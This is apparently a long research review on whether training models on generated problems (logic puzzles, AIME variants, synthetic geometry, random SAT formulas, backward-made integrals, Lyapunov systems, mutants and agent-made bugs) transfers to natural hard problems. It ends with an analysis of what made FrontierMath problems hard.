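Training on logic puzzles is a stricter test of transfer, because the puzzles contain no mathematics like that in the test. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave who had told the truth, which is impossible. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight. The generator controls the number of islanders and the complexity of their statements.

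The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven islanders. Its accuracy on puzzles with eight islanders rose from 1% to 67%. They report gains of 125% on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and 38% on AMC problems. These gains are relative to the model's scores before this training, so a rise from 4% to 9% would count as 125%, as would a rise from 20% to 45%. The results also don't show how much the same amount of training on ordinary mathematics would have improved the scores.

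Xie and colleagues suggest that the model developed abstract ways of solving problems, such as checking its work and exploring alternatives. Its answers grew from about 500 to 2,000 tokens, and words such as "verify" became more common. As with Motwani and colleagues' chains, a habit of writing longer answers could explain the gain on AIME. That would still be transfer, but training on many other kinds of puzzles, including easy ones, might instill the habit equally well.

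A stronger starting model gained much less. *SAT-RL* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on logic puzzles, and its accuracy on the separate Enigmata puzzle collection rose from 33.9% to 59.9%. On AIME 2025, with eight attempts at each problem, correct attempts rose only from 208 to 212 out of 240. The model solved 28 of the 30 problems at least once both before and after training, so the test had little room to show a gain. AIME is a natural test, but by 2026 a small open model can solve nearly all of it, so transfer to AIME is limited evidence of transfer to frontier problems.

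The best evidence that training on puzzles can help more than training on ordinary data comes from varied collections of puzzles. *SynLogic* (2025) assembled 35 kinds of logic task for training. When Zeng and colleagues trained a strong 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 of their generators, its average over six reasoning benchmarks rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's original training raised the average by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computation. But the model had already trained on the original data for a long time, which gives any new data an advantage in this comparison, so new natural problems might have helped as much.

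### Variants of competition problems

A language model can write new problems that stay close to natural ones, but it usually has to supply the answers too, and those are less reliable than answers computed by a program. In *Question Begets Question*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from 1,005 AIME problems set between 1983 and 2024 and had GPT-5-mini write variants. For example, a variant might ask for the number of zeros at the end of 100! in base 12 instead of base 10, or for the radius of a triangle's inscribed circle instead of its area. The instructions were meant to preserve the skill each problem tests without making the problems steadily harder.

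The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B over 20 rounds, with 300 new problems in each. After each round, they chose the problems that the model now solved in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts, and GPT-5-mini wrote the next round's variants from those. They tested the model on all 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, which were set after the model's release.

| Training | Updates by reinforcement learning | Problems solved (%) |
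|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.6 |
| Worked solutions to the original problems | 0 | 9.5 |
| The same, then the original problems | 500 | 11.5 |
| The same, then simple variants | 2,943 | 12.1 |
| New variants, shuffled | 3,000 | 14.4 |
| New variants, in order | 3,000 | 16.5 |
| New variants written from harder problems | 3,000 | 11.4 |

The best version solved about three more problems than the baseline, which was trained on the original problems, but the baseline had only a sixth as many updates. The baseline had also reached 13.65% in one evaluation after 200 updates before its score dropped. Extra updates alone can't explain the gain, since the version trained on simple variants had nearly as many and improved by only half a point. But each score comes from a single trained model, tested three times, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of the gain.

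Bao and colleagues also report that the model's accuracy rose from 0% to 5.3% on 499 older AIME problems that it had failed on every sampled attempt before reinforcement learning. These problems belong to the same pool of 1,005 whose worked solutions the model was trained on at the start, although Bao and colleagues describe them as never seen in training. Accuracy would probably have risen somewhat even without any learning, because a model that fails a problem 16 times may succeed on the next attempt.

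Writing variants from harder problems, which the model solved in only 1 to 7 of 16 attempts, removed nearly all of the advantage. With these variants, the score rose to 14.2% halfway through training and then fell back. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, took a more favourable view of difficulty after building problems from a model's failures. They trained a model on ordinary problems and noted which ones it kept getting wrong. A language model extracted the concepts behind those problems and combined them into 40,000 new problems. Other models checked the new problems and supplied answers, and the researchers kept the problems of suitable difficulty.

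The control model continued training on the original problems for the same number of steps. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training on the generated problems raised the average over eight tests from 46.7% to 56.7%. With 32 attempts per problem, the model trained on generated problems scored 18.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.5% on AIME 2025, while the control scored 14.5% and 6.5%. This comparison is better evidence than one with an untrained model, but the control repeated old problems while the other model saw 40,000 new ones. Open-Reasoner-7B, which started from the same base model and trained on human-labelled problems, scored 16.8% and 17.9% on the same contests, so generated problems may have little advantage over fresh human ones.

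Liang and colleagues then compared generated problems of three difficulties, with 40,000 of each. They classed a problem as simple if the model solved it in five to seven of eight attempts, medium if it did so in three to five, and hard if it did so in one to four. Training on simple problems helped fastest, but the gains soon stopped, while hard problems gave slower gains that continued for longer. This is the most direct support here for the idea that harder generated problems improve a model more, but the "hard" set included problems the model already solved up to half the time.

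The two studies don't really contradict each other, because Liang and colleagues varied the difficulty of the training problems, while Bao and colleagues varied the difficulty of the problems from which GPT-5-mini wrote new ones. In every version, Bao and colleagues preferred to train on variants that the model solved about half the time. Both studies measured difficulty by the model's own success rate. Neither took a fixed kind of problem and added steps or distractors, so neither can show that those forms of difficulty help. When Liang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write, check and answer its own problems, its average scores fell from 21.6% to 19.8% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 17.8% on AIME 2025. They attribute this partly to the generated problems not being complex enough.

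### Olympiad geometry from random diagrams

The strongest older case avoids many of these doubts because the model never trained on human problems. *Solving Olympiad Geometry Without Human Demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, which learned from about 100 million generated theorems. A program drew random diagrams, derived whatever facts it could, and traced each fact back to the points it depended on. In about 9 million cases, the proof needed a point that the theorem didn't mention, such as the midpoint of a side. A language model learned to suggest such points, and a symbolic program worked out their consequences.

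Adding a point is often the creative step in a geometry proof. On 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the symbolic program solved 14 by itself, 18 with human-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the language model, close to the average gold medallist's 25.9. Extra training on the proofs that needed added points accounted for two of those 25. This is clear transfer from generated problems to natural ones that challenge exceptional students, though in a field where a program can check every step.

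Trinh, Wu and colleagues compared the length of AlphaGeometry's proofs with contestants' average scores. Of the problems it solved, the three that contestants found hardest also had the longest proofs, but proof length correlated little with scores on the easier ones. A generator that ranked these problems by proof length would therefore identify the three hardest but order the rest poorly.

AlphaGeometry2 (2025) solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems from 2000 to 2024. It used more varied generated data, but also a stronger language model and a faster symbolic program, so its improvement can't be credited to the data alone. Results from a rival approach weaken the case for learning from generated data. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random reaches the level of a silver medallist, and that handwritten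 rules for choosing them solve 28 of the original 30 problems. So a fast enough search can find many of the extra points that seem to require insight, without any training.

### Gains that don't depend on the problems

Most of the language-model studies above used Qwen models, which can improve even when the training rewards are wrong or random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards, rewards for wrong answers, or random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by about 29, 24 and 21 points respectively. The wrong and random rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. The researchers think the training brought out useful habits Qwen already had, such as reasoning in code.

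Liang and colleagues' results for the same model show how misleading a starting score can be. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 72.0% of the competition problems in MATH-500 but only 43.2% of the school problems in GSM8K. After ordinary training, it solved 90.2% of the school problems. Its low starting score on them was probably due to answers that weren't in the expected form rather than to weak arithmetic, and almost any training that rewards a properly finished answer would fix that.

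This makes comparisons with an untrained Qwen model weak evidence, including the 125% gain from knights and knaves. A control trained on ordinary problems is much better, since it should pick up the same habits, but small tests still leave uncertainty. Liang and colleagues report that in a single run on AIME 2025, their 32-billion-parameter model scored 40.0% and its control 6.7%, a lead of 33.3 points. Over 32 runs, the lead was 7.2 points. Their headline gain of 7.7 points across eight tests uses the single runs, and substituting the 32-run averages for the two AIME tests reduces it to 4.3.

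### New methods, or old ones used more often

Even a real gain might not mean that a model has learned anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when both had a few attempts at each problem, but fewer when both had a great many. This suggests that training makes a model more likely to use methods it already has. If so, generated problems may not supply the ideas that frontier problems need, although a model did learn to solve DELTA's factory puzzles after failing every attempt before training.

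Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that training can raise or lower the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. They trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 ordinary mathematics problems, so their results concern reinforcement learning in general. Its success rate on single attempts at AIME 2024 rose from 15.7% to 33.5%, but the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. On AIME 2025, that share rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. AIME is too small to settle this dispute, since each change in that share came from just two problems. On one of them, the original model had been right once in 1,024 attempts and the trained model never was.

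Results were clearer on a generated task, BoxNet from Reasoning Gym, in which the model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets. After the mathematics training, Qwen solved 51 of 100 puzzles at least once in 1,024 attempts, up from 34. A Gemma model with the same training solved 30, up from 16. On one puzzle, Gemma's number of correct plans rose from 0 to 749.

The researchers also looked at how the Qwen model solved problems. For each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming, they took 16 answers from the original model and 16 from the trained one, then used another language model to group the answers by strategy. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all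 16 of the original model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search.

Those strategies may not have been new to the model. If the original model used a strategy in 5% of its answers, a set of 16 answers would have about a 44% chance of not including it. A second set of answers from the original model would also contain some strategies missing from the first. The 12.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how much the model learned. The fall in variety does fit the idea that training concentrates a model on fewer methods.

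Cheng and colleagues propose a simple account in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. In their account, training multiplies the chance of picking each strategy on a new problem by a factor that depends on how much it favoured that strategy on similar problems. This can make rare strategies common, which would look like learning a new method in any test with a limited number of attempts, and it can also make useful strategies disappear. After training that included programming problems, one model stopped using an efficient method for adding up the differences between all pairs in a long list. Before training, it had solved that problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but afterwards every program it wrote was too slow.

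If this account is right, training on puzzles helps with natural problems when both require the same strategies. Making a puzzle larger would help if it made a poor strategy fail and a better one succeed, but adding more steps of the same kind might not. The results would also be hard to predict. Qwen and Gemma both improved at AIME after the same mathematics training, but on OMEGA's generated problems Qwen rose from 11.4% to 17.7% while Gemma fell from 14.0% to 13.8%. On a test of using software tools, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7% and Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%.

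Training on generated problems can raise scores on natural ones, at least in competition mathematics. Whether this works better than the same amount of training on ordinary problems is less certain, because the best results come from small tests or from comparisons with controls that got no new problems. There is little evidence that constructed difficulty itself produces the gains. To find out, researchers could compare training on single problems that a model solves 40% of the time with training on pairs of easier problems where it gets both right 40% of the time. Both sets would offer a similar chance to learn, so if the pairs led to higher scores on natural hard problems, their extra length would be a much more credible cause.

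## What happened when constructed problems were compared with real ones

Training on generated problems can improve a model for reasons that have little to do with how closely those problems resemble real ones. Researchers in logic, symbolic mathematics and software testing have compared the two kinds of problem more directly, by giving both to the same solvers or by training on one and testing on the other.

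### Random formulas and industrial ones

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The formula is usually a list of clauses such as "A, or not B, or C", and every clause needs at least one true part. Engineers translate practical questions into this form, such as whether any input makes a redesigned circuit behave differently from the old one. Researchers call the resulting formulas "industrial".

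A random generator is much simpler. For each clause, it picks three variables and negates each one with a 50% chance. The experimenter chooses the number of variables, n, and the number of clauses, m. Any given assignment of true and false satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. This average falls below one at about 5.19 clauses per variable. Most large formulas already have no solutions above about 4.26 clauses per variable, but a few with enormous numbers of solutions pull up the average. With 100 variables and 426 clauses, the average is about 250,000 solutions, though roughly half the formulas have none.

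Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor proposed in 1991 that the hardest instances of many search problems lie near a boundary like this one. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, found the same pattern in random formulas. A solver usually finds a solution quickly when there are few clauses and soon reaches contradictions that rule one out when there are many, so the long searches come in between. Adding clauses therefore makes a formula harder up to the boundary and easier after it, whereas adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi always lengthens the solution. The ratio indicates only how hard a formula typically is. Gent and Walsh (1994) found a few extraordinarily hard formulas in regions where most are easy.

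The peak gave researchers a convenient supply of small, hard test problems, but the solvers that do best on random formulas often don't do best on industrial ones. The SAT Competition used to give separate prizes for the two kinds. In 2013, probSAT won on satisfiable random formulas, and Lingeling won the main contest on formulas from applications. ProbSAT uses local search, which starts with a complete assignment and changes variables to repair broken clauses. Lingeling uses conflict-driven clause learning, which sets variables one at a time, follows the consequences, and, when it reaches a contradiction, adds a clause that rules out the combination responsible. A conflict-driven solver may handle an industrial formula with a million variables but fail on a random one with several hundred. Part of the difference comes from what users need, since local search cannot prove that a formula has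 no solution, and an engineer checking a circuit often wants that proof.

The rest of the explanation seems to be the structure of the formulas. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) found that the variables in industrial formulas fall into groups, with few clauses linking one group to another. Random formulas have almost no such grouping. The paper also found that the clauses a conflict-driven solver learns tend to break up the original groups, and some solvers now use this to search faster.

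Adding groups could therefore make random formulas more realistic. One generator, the community attachment model, lets the experimenter choose how strongly the variables cluster, but its formulas only partly matched industrial ones. *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) notes that grouping correlates with how well conflict-driven solvers perform, but it proves that some strongly grouped formulas from this generator are very likely to require exponentially long proofs of the kind these solvers construct. Grouping alone can't make a formula easy. For example, ten copies of a hard formula that share no variables form ten perfectly separate groups, and solving all ten is no easier than solving one. Industrial formulas probably have some further structure that the generator leaves out.

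A solver could eventually settle any of these formulas by trying every assignment, without finding a new concept. But the people who design solvers did need new ideas, and clause learning was one of the most useful. Judging it by random formulas alone would have meant badly underestimating it. Generated problems can therefore mislead people who use them to choose between methods, even when the problems are undoubtedly hard.

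### Integrals made from their answers

A generator of random SAT formulas doesn't need to produce the answers, because a solver can find them. Random integrals often have no answer in elementary functions, and when they do, it can be hard to find. Lample and Charton (2019) used three methods to get around this in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*.

Their forward method writes a random function and asks a computer algebra system to integrate it, discarding the function if the system fails. Their backward method uses the derivative of a random function as the problem, and differentiation is always possible and very fast. The third method uses integration by parts. If F and G are random functions with derivatives f and g, then

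∫Fg = FG − ∫fG

so whenever the collection already contains the integral of fG, the program can work out the integral of Fg.

The backward method rarely produces some very simple problems, such as integrating x³ sin x, because a program that writes random functions is very unlikely to write the answer, −x³ cos x + 3x² sin x + 6x cos x − 6 sin x. Differentiation also tends to make expressions longer, so backward problems are usually longer than their answers. Backward problems average 70 symbols and their answers 21, while forward problems average 19 symbols and their answers 50.

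Lample and Charton trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on different combinations of these problems. They let it make 50 guesses at each integral and counted it as solved if any guess was right. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Training problems | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
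| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The backward-trained model was nearly perfect on new problems made the same way, but it failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin x. Lample and Charton think it had learned that integrating makes expressions shorter. The by-parts results fit this explanation. By-parts problems, like forward ones, tend to be short and have longer answers, and the forward-trained model solved most of them without having trained on any.

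Adding by-parts problems to the backward training set restored less than half of the missing accuracy on forward problems. Adding forward problems restored nearly all of it, but those 20 million examples came from the same generator as the test, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on problems from a source it wasn't trained on.

The choice of generator also affects comparisons between solvers. On 500 backward problems, the model solved 99.6% and Mathematica, given 30 seconds per problem, solved 84.0%. In one problem that Mathematica missed, the answer is the inverse sine of 4x⁴ − 14x³ + x². The problem contains the square of that polynomial, multiplied out, which makes it hard to recognise. When Lample and Charton rewrote it in factored form, Mathematica solved the integral. The backward method routinely produces hidden patterns like this, and a model trained on 40 million backward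 problems gets a lot of practice at spotting them. Forward problems could not provide a fair comparison, because a computer algebra system had already solved every one of them.

A later paper, *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023), argues that the training and test expressions are too alike, with many differing only in their coefficients. *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions* (2024) similarly criticizes all three methods and adds that they almost never produce certain integrals that nearly any computer algebra system can solve. If the papers are right, repetition in the generated data partly explains even the 99.7% scores.

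Both the forward and backward problems are artificial, so this experiment doesn't compare generated integrals with ones that a physicist might need. The result is still discouraging for constructed difficulty, because accuracy fell by more than 70 percentage points when only the way of making the problems changed. Problems that need a new concept would presumably differ even more from the training problems.

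### Lyapunov functions

Working backwards had a better result on a harder problem. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, studied systems of equations that describe how several quantities change over time, such as the positions of planets. They wanted to know whether a system that starts near a resting point stays near it forever. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov showed that it does if one can find a function V that behaves somewhat like energy. V has to be zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and infinitely large far away, and it must never increase as the system moves. If the system is ẋ = f(x), the last condition is

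∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ 0

where ∇V is the direction in which V rises fastest. Nobody has a general method for finding such functions.

It is much easier to start with V and build a system to fit. For example, let V = x² + y². The direction of fastest descent is (−2x, −2y), and movement in the direction (y, −x) leaves V unchanged. Adding xy times the second direction to the first gives the system

ẋ = −2x + xy²
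ẏ = −2y − x²y

As this system moves, V changes at the rate −4x² − 4y², so it falls until the system comes to rest. A solver gets only the two equations and has to find V.

Alfarano and colleagues took care to remove shortcuts. If the program used only the direction of fastest descent, the solver could recover V by integrating. If it chose the sideways directions in the most obvious way, they would contain a factor that depends on the length of ∇V, and a model could learn to infer V from it. The researchers therefore scaled the descent by random amounts, chose sideways directions without that factor, and simplified the final equations to hide how the program had made them.

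The researchers trained a transformer on a million backward-made systems of polynomial equations, then tested it on forward-made ones, which they got by writing random systems and keeping those that an existing algorithm could solve. In some tests the model had to find a Lyapunov function, and in others a *barrier function*, which only has to be zero or positive and is slightly easier to find. The model again had 50 guesses. The table shows how many systems it solved after the researchers added a few forward examples to the million backward ones.

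| Forward examples added | Lyapunov test (%) | Barrier test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 35 |
| 30 with barrier functions | 75 | 61 |
| 300 with barrier functions | 83 | 89 |
| 30,000 with barrier functions | 89 | 95 |
| 100 with Lyapunov functions | 82 | 29 |
| 10,000 with Lyapunov functions | 86 | 38 |

Even without forward examples, the model transferred far better than the backward-trained integration model. The 300 barrier examples, only 0.03% of the training data, raised accuracy on barrier problems by 54 points. Just 30 examples raised it by 26 points, though so few surely can't teach much mathematics. The model had probably learned most of what it needed from the backward problems, but not that the test accepted a weaker kind of function. Adding 10,000 forward examples with Lyapunov functions barely improved accuracy on the barrier test, which supports this reading.

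Alfarano and colleagues then wrote random systems whose answers nobody knew, and removed those that a quick calculation showed were unstable. A model trained on the backward systems plus 300 barrier examples found Lyapunov functions for 11.8% of the polynomial systems with two or three equations and 10.1% of those with up to five. The best existing tool they tried found them for 4.3% and 2.1%. For non-polynomial systems, where no algorithm exists, a model with more varied training found them for 12.7%. A separate program checked the answers. These percentages are hard to interpret as success rates because many of the random systems may be unstable and have no Lyapunov function.

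Backward generation only partly explains the polynomial results. A model trained only on forward-generated barrier problems solved 11.7% of the smaller systems, about the same as the backward model, and 8.0% of the larger ones. The clearest advantage of backward generation is that it also supplies training data for larger systems and for kinds of equation that no existing algorithm can handle.

Further training on its own solutions also improved the model. Adding 1,000 of its checked solutions for random systems to the training data raised its success rate on new random systems from 11.7% to 13.5% for the smaller ones and from 9.6% to 11.9% for the larger ones. Adding 5,000 didn't raise these rates any further, and accuracy on the forward-made Lyapunov test fell from 84% to 72%.

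The work on Lyapunov functions is one of the best examples of generated problems helping with unsolved ones. But a program also generated the unsolved systems, and most were unsolved only because no one had tried. The model also solved 84% of a set of simpler systems, compared with 9.33% for 25 master's students, but each student had only 30 minutes for three systems. Better evidence is that the model rediscovered a non-polynomial Lyapunov function for a polynomial system that mathematicians had studied in 2011.

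Lyapunov took the hardest conceptual step in 1892, when he worked out what kind of function would settle the question. The generator, the model and the checking program all rely on his definition. Many open problems may be like this, with a clear description of what to look for but no good way to find it. The Lyapunov study gives some reason to expect that generated data can help with those problems, but it provides little evidence about problems for which nobody has yet worked out what to look for.

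### Mutants and real bugs

Software testing allows a closer comparison with real problems because programmers keep records of their bugs and fixes. A *mutant* is a copy of a program with one small artificial fault, such as a deleted line or a "less than" sign in place of "less than or equal to". Researchers use mutants to grade test suites, the collections of checks that programmers run on their code. A suite that detects more mutants should also detect more real bugs.

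Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, whereas faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. The real faults in that study all came from one program, and a later team using a different tool to make mutants found only a weak relationship between mutants and real faults in the same program. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) used far more data in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, with 357 real faults from five large Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they compared the programmers' tests with and without a test that exposes it. The fault is *coupled* to any mutants that this test catches and the other tests miss.

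By this measure, 73% of the real faults were coupled to at least one mutant. Much of this coupling arose because the new tests ran code that no earlier test had reached. When the added test didn't reach new code, it caught additional mutants in only 59% of cases. Even so, mutants were useful for grading tests. Just and colleagues generated thousands of test suites and compared those that caught a given fault with those that missed it, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that caught the fault scored significantly higher on mutants.

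Stronger or additional rules for making mutants, such as one that swaps two inputs of the same type, would have covered 32 of the 95 uncoupled faults. For the other 63, no obvious rule would work. In one, a programmer had tested whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them, which goes wrong when the product is too large for the number format. In the largest group, with 37 faults, someone had to change or rewrite an incorrect algorithm. This group made up about a tenth of all the faults in the study, and the generator had nothing corresponding to it. These bugs are the most like problems that require a different method, although choosing a better algorithm is often routine work for a programmer.

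Mutants worked much less well for comparing tools that search for the faulty line in a program. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, used 2,995 artificial faults to repeat earlier comparisons and got mostly the same rankings, though usually by tiny margins. On 310 real faults, 40% of the earlier results were reversed and the other 60% were no longer statistically significant. For example, Metallaxis had beaten Ochiai on artificial faults but lost to it on real ones. Ochiai looks for lines that failing tests run more often than passing ones. Metallaxis creates its own mutants by making small changes to the program, then checks how each change affects the test results. It probably has an advantage when the fault is itself a mutant, because one of its changes may undo the fault.

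*Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021) also found a reversal. Statistical methods like Ochiai did better on artificial faults, while tracing back through the steps that led to a wrong result did better on real ones. The artificial and real faults came from different collections of programs, so differences between the programs could explain some of the reversal. Pearson and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, and it resembles what happened with random SAT formulas. Mutants can be good enough for telling a strong test suite from a weak one, yet comparing bug-finding tools on those same mutants can still lead people to choose the wrong tool.

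### Bugs that coding agents make by accident

Developers of coding agents, AI systems that edit and run code by themselves, need bugs for both training and testing. SWE-smith, a widely used collection, contains bugs made by altering working code with fixed rules or a language model until a test fails. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) argued that such bugs are too small and too similar, and tried two alternatives. In BugInstruct, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 adds a subtle bug on purpose. In FeatAdd, the same agent tries to add a new feature without breaking anything, and the researchers keep the result if it breaks an existing test.

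They compared these with R2E-Gym, which recreates bugs by undoing changes people made, and with SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real problems reported by users of open-source software. The last column shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 fixed the bugs, using the same tools throughout.

| Source of the bugs | Average length of the code change (tokens) | Files changed | Fixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
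| SWE-bench Verified | 394 | 1.2 | 66.9 |
| R2E-Gym | 353 | 2.6 | 63.5 |
| SWE-smith | 598 | 1.2 | 65.9 |
| BugInstruct | 435 | 1.3 | 54.6 |
| FeatAdd | 4,376 | 4.2 | 41.4 |

Sonwane and colleagues say that FeatAdd bugs are closer to real ones because they include a similar mix of types, as classified with a language model's help. SWE-smith had too many simple logic errors. BugInstruct had too many bugs in which the program fails to keep track of its stored data, which is unsurprising because the instructions to the agent suggested several bugs of this sort. But FeatAdd's changes are the least realistic of the four collections in size, at eleven times the length of those in SWE-bench Verified. This comparison is a little unfair to FeatAdd, because each change includes a whole new feature and the mistake itself may be a single line. Claude fixed SWE-smith bugs almost exactly as often as real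 ones, so two sets can be equally hard for a model and still contain different kinds of problems.

Which set of bugs was hardest also depended on the model. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both did worst on FeatAdd, but GPT-4o did worse on BugInstruct, where it fixed 13.4% of the bugs, than on FeatAdd, where it fixed 18.5%.

To compare the collections as training data, the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 5,600 of Claude's successful fixes from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 25.0% to 49.9%. They then trained copies on 1,200 more fixes from a single source. The score rose to 51.9% with FeatAdd, 50.7% with R2E-Gym and 50.5% with SWE-smith, and stayed at 49.9% with BugInstruct. FeatAdd's accidental bugs therefore did better than BugInstruct's deliberate ones, but the lead was about ten problems out of 500, and about six over R2E-Gym. With the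 smaller Qwen3-14B, the same kind of training on FeatAdd lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although reinforcement learning on those bugs raised it to 42.2%.

The model that wrote the fixes mattered far more than the source of the bugs. When Sonwane and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B in a similar way on fixes by GPT-5, it scored only 31.4%, even though GPT-5 had fixed more of the bugs than Claude. They think Claude's fixes were better training data because Claude wrote out more of its reasoning as it worked. An effect that large could easily hide any benefit from more realistic bugs.

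The harder bugs had no clear advantage on the hardest real problems either. On 45 problems that would take an expert more than an hour, the copy trained on FeatAdd scored 14.1% and the one trained on SWE-smith scored 15.6%. FeatAdd's changes typically span several files, but on 40 real problems that also do, training on it gave 1.7%, compared with 2.5% for SWE-smith or R2E-Gym. These differences each amount to less than one problem, which is too small to show which collection is best, but they give no sign that training on artificial multi-file bugs taught the model to handle real ones.

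Sonwane and colleagues point out that their method may become less useful as models improve, because an agent that rarely breaks anything while adding features will produce few bugs. The bugs also occur only in programs that used to work, so each one certainly has a solution, even if finding it takes ingenuity.

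## What made recently solved frontier problems hard?

A bug that a coding agent introduces into a working program is certain to have a fix, but an open problem in mathematics is not guaranteed to have a solution. In 2026, AI systems solved a number of these open problems. The solutions should contain new ideas if frontier problems require them, whereas mathematicians should recognise most of the content if such problems mostly need wide knowledge, accurate work and many attempts.

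### What the problem-setters thought was hard

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems that the research organisation Epoch AI collected from more than 60 mathematicians. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that a specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. A program can check each answer, and a solver has less than a 1% chance of guessing it. In November 2024 no leading model solved more than 2% of the problems.

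The problem-setters rated most of the problems from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precision and creativity they demand. According to Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*, the background scale runs from advanced high-school mathematics to specialised research knowledge, and creativity is estimated in hours of an expert's time. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* compared these ratings with the results of Deep Think, a 2025 Google model that solved 29% of the problems in the three lower tiers.

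| What the problem demands | Correlation with Deep Think's success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | −0.22 | below 0.00001 |
| Precision | −0.24 | below 0.00001 |
| Creativity | −0.09 | 0.07 |

Deep Think did worse on problems that demand more knowledge or precision. It did only slightly worse on those that demand more creativity, and that difference could be chance. Epoch AI saw the same pattern in most of the models it had tested. At face value, this favours the view that hard problems mostly demand more knowledge and more careful work.

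But all three correlations are weak. Squaring the largest suggests that precision accounts for only about 6% of the variation in success. Inconsistent ratings will correlate weakly with anything, and creativity is probably the hardest of the three to rate consistently. Hours of an expert's time are also an odd measure of creativity, because an expert can spend hours on work that needs no new idea.

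*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that the small model o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath but did very badly on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which need little background but require a full proof.

### Knowledge and calculation in place of an idea

Epoch AI points out that knowledge can partly replace creativity, because a solver who knows more of the literature has less to invent. One sample FrontierMath problem concerns a function called the stack-sorting map. It takes only a short calculation for anyone who knows a formula that Defant published in 2020, but other solvers have to derive the formula first. Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula but credited the wrong paper. At other times it worked out small cases and guessed the general rule from them.

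Calculation can replace an idea too. A problem from AIME 2025 rotates the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° counterclockwise about the origin and asks where the new curve meets the old one in the fourth quadrant, where x is positive and y is negative. Most models apply the rotation formula and solve

3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0

A person might notice that the parabola is symmetric about the y-axis, so rotating it by 60° gives the same curve as reflecting it in the line y = −√3x. The parabola therefore meets its rotated image wherever it crosses this line, and it is enough to solve x² − 4 = −√3x, which gives x = (√19 − √3)/2, or about 1.31. Noticing the symmetry avoids the quartic, but a solver that can readily work through the quartic needs only a routine calculation.

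Repeated attempts help as well. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system from 2025, solved 27% of the lower-tier problems in one run and 49% at least once in 16 runs, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Bartosz Naskręcki, who wrote one of the hardest FrontierMath problems, says that it takes seven conceptual steps, each with its own insight. Only one of 11 AI attempts reached the right answer, but together the attempts covered most of the solution. Under the pʰ model, a solver with a 71% chance at each of seven steps would solve the problem about one time in eleven. The models seem able to produce most of the ideas that Naskręcki's problem needs, but rarely all of them in the same attempt.

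Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, originally had 50 problems. Deep Think solved 10% of them, and GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38%. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI also reported that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the earlier difficulty may have come from mistakes in the questions or answers.

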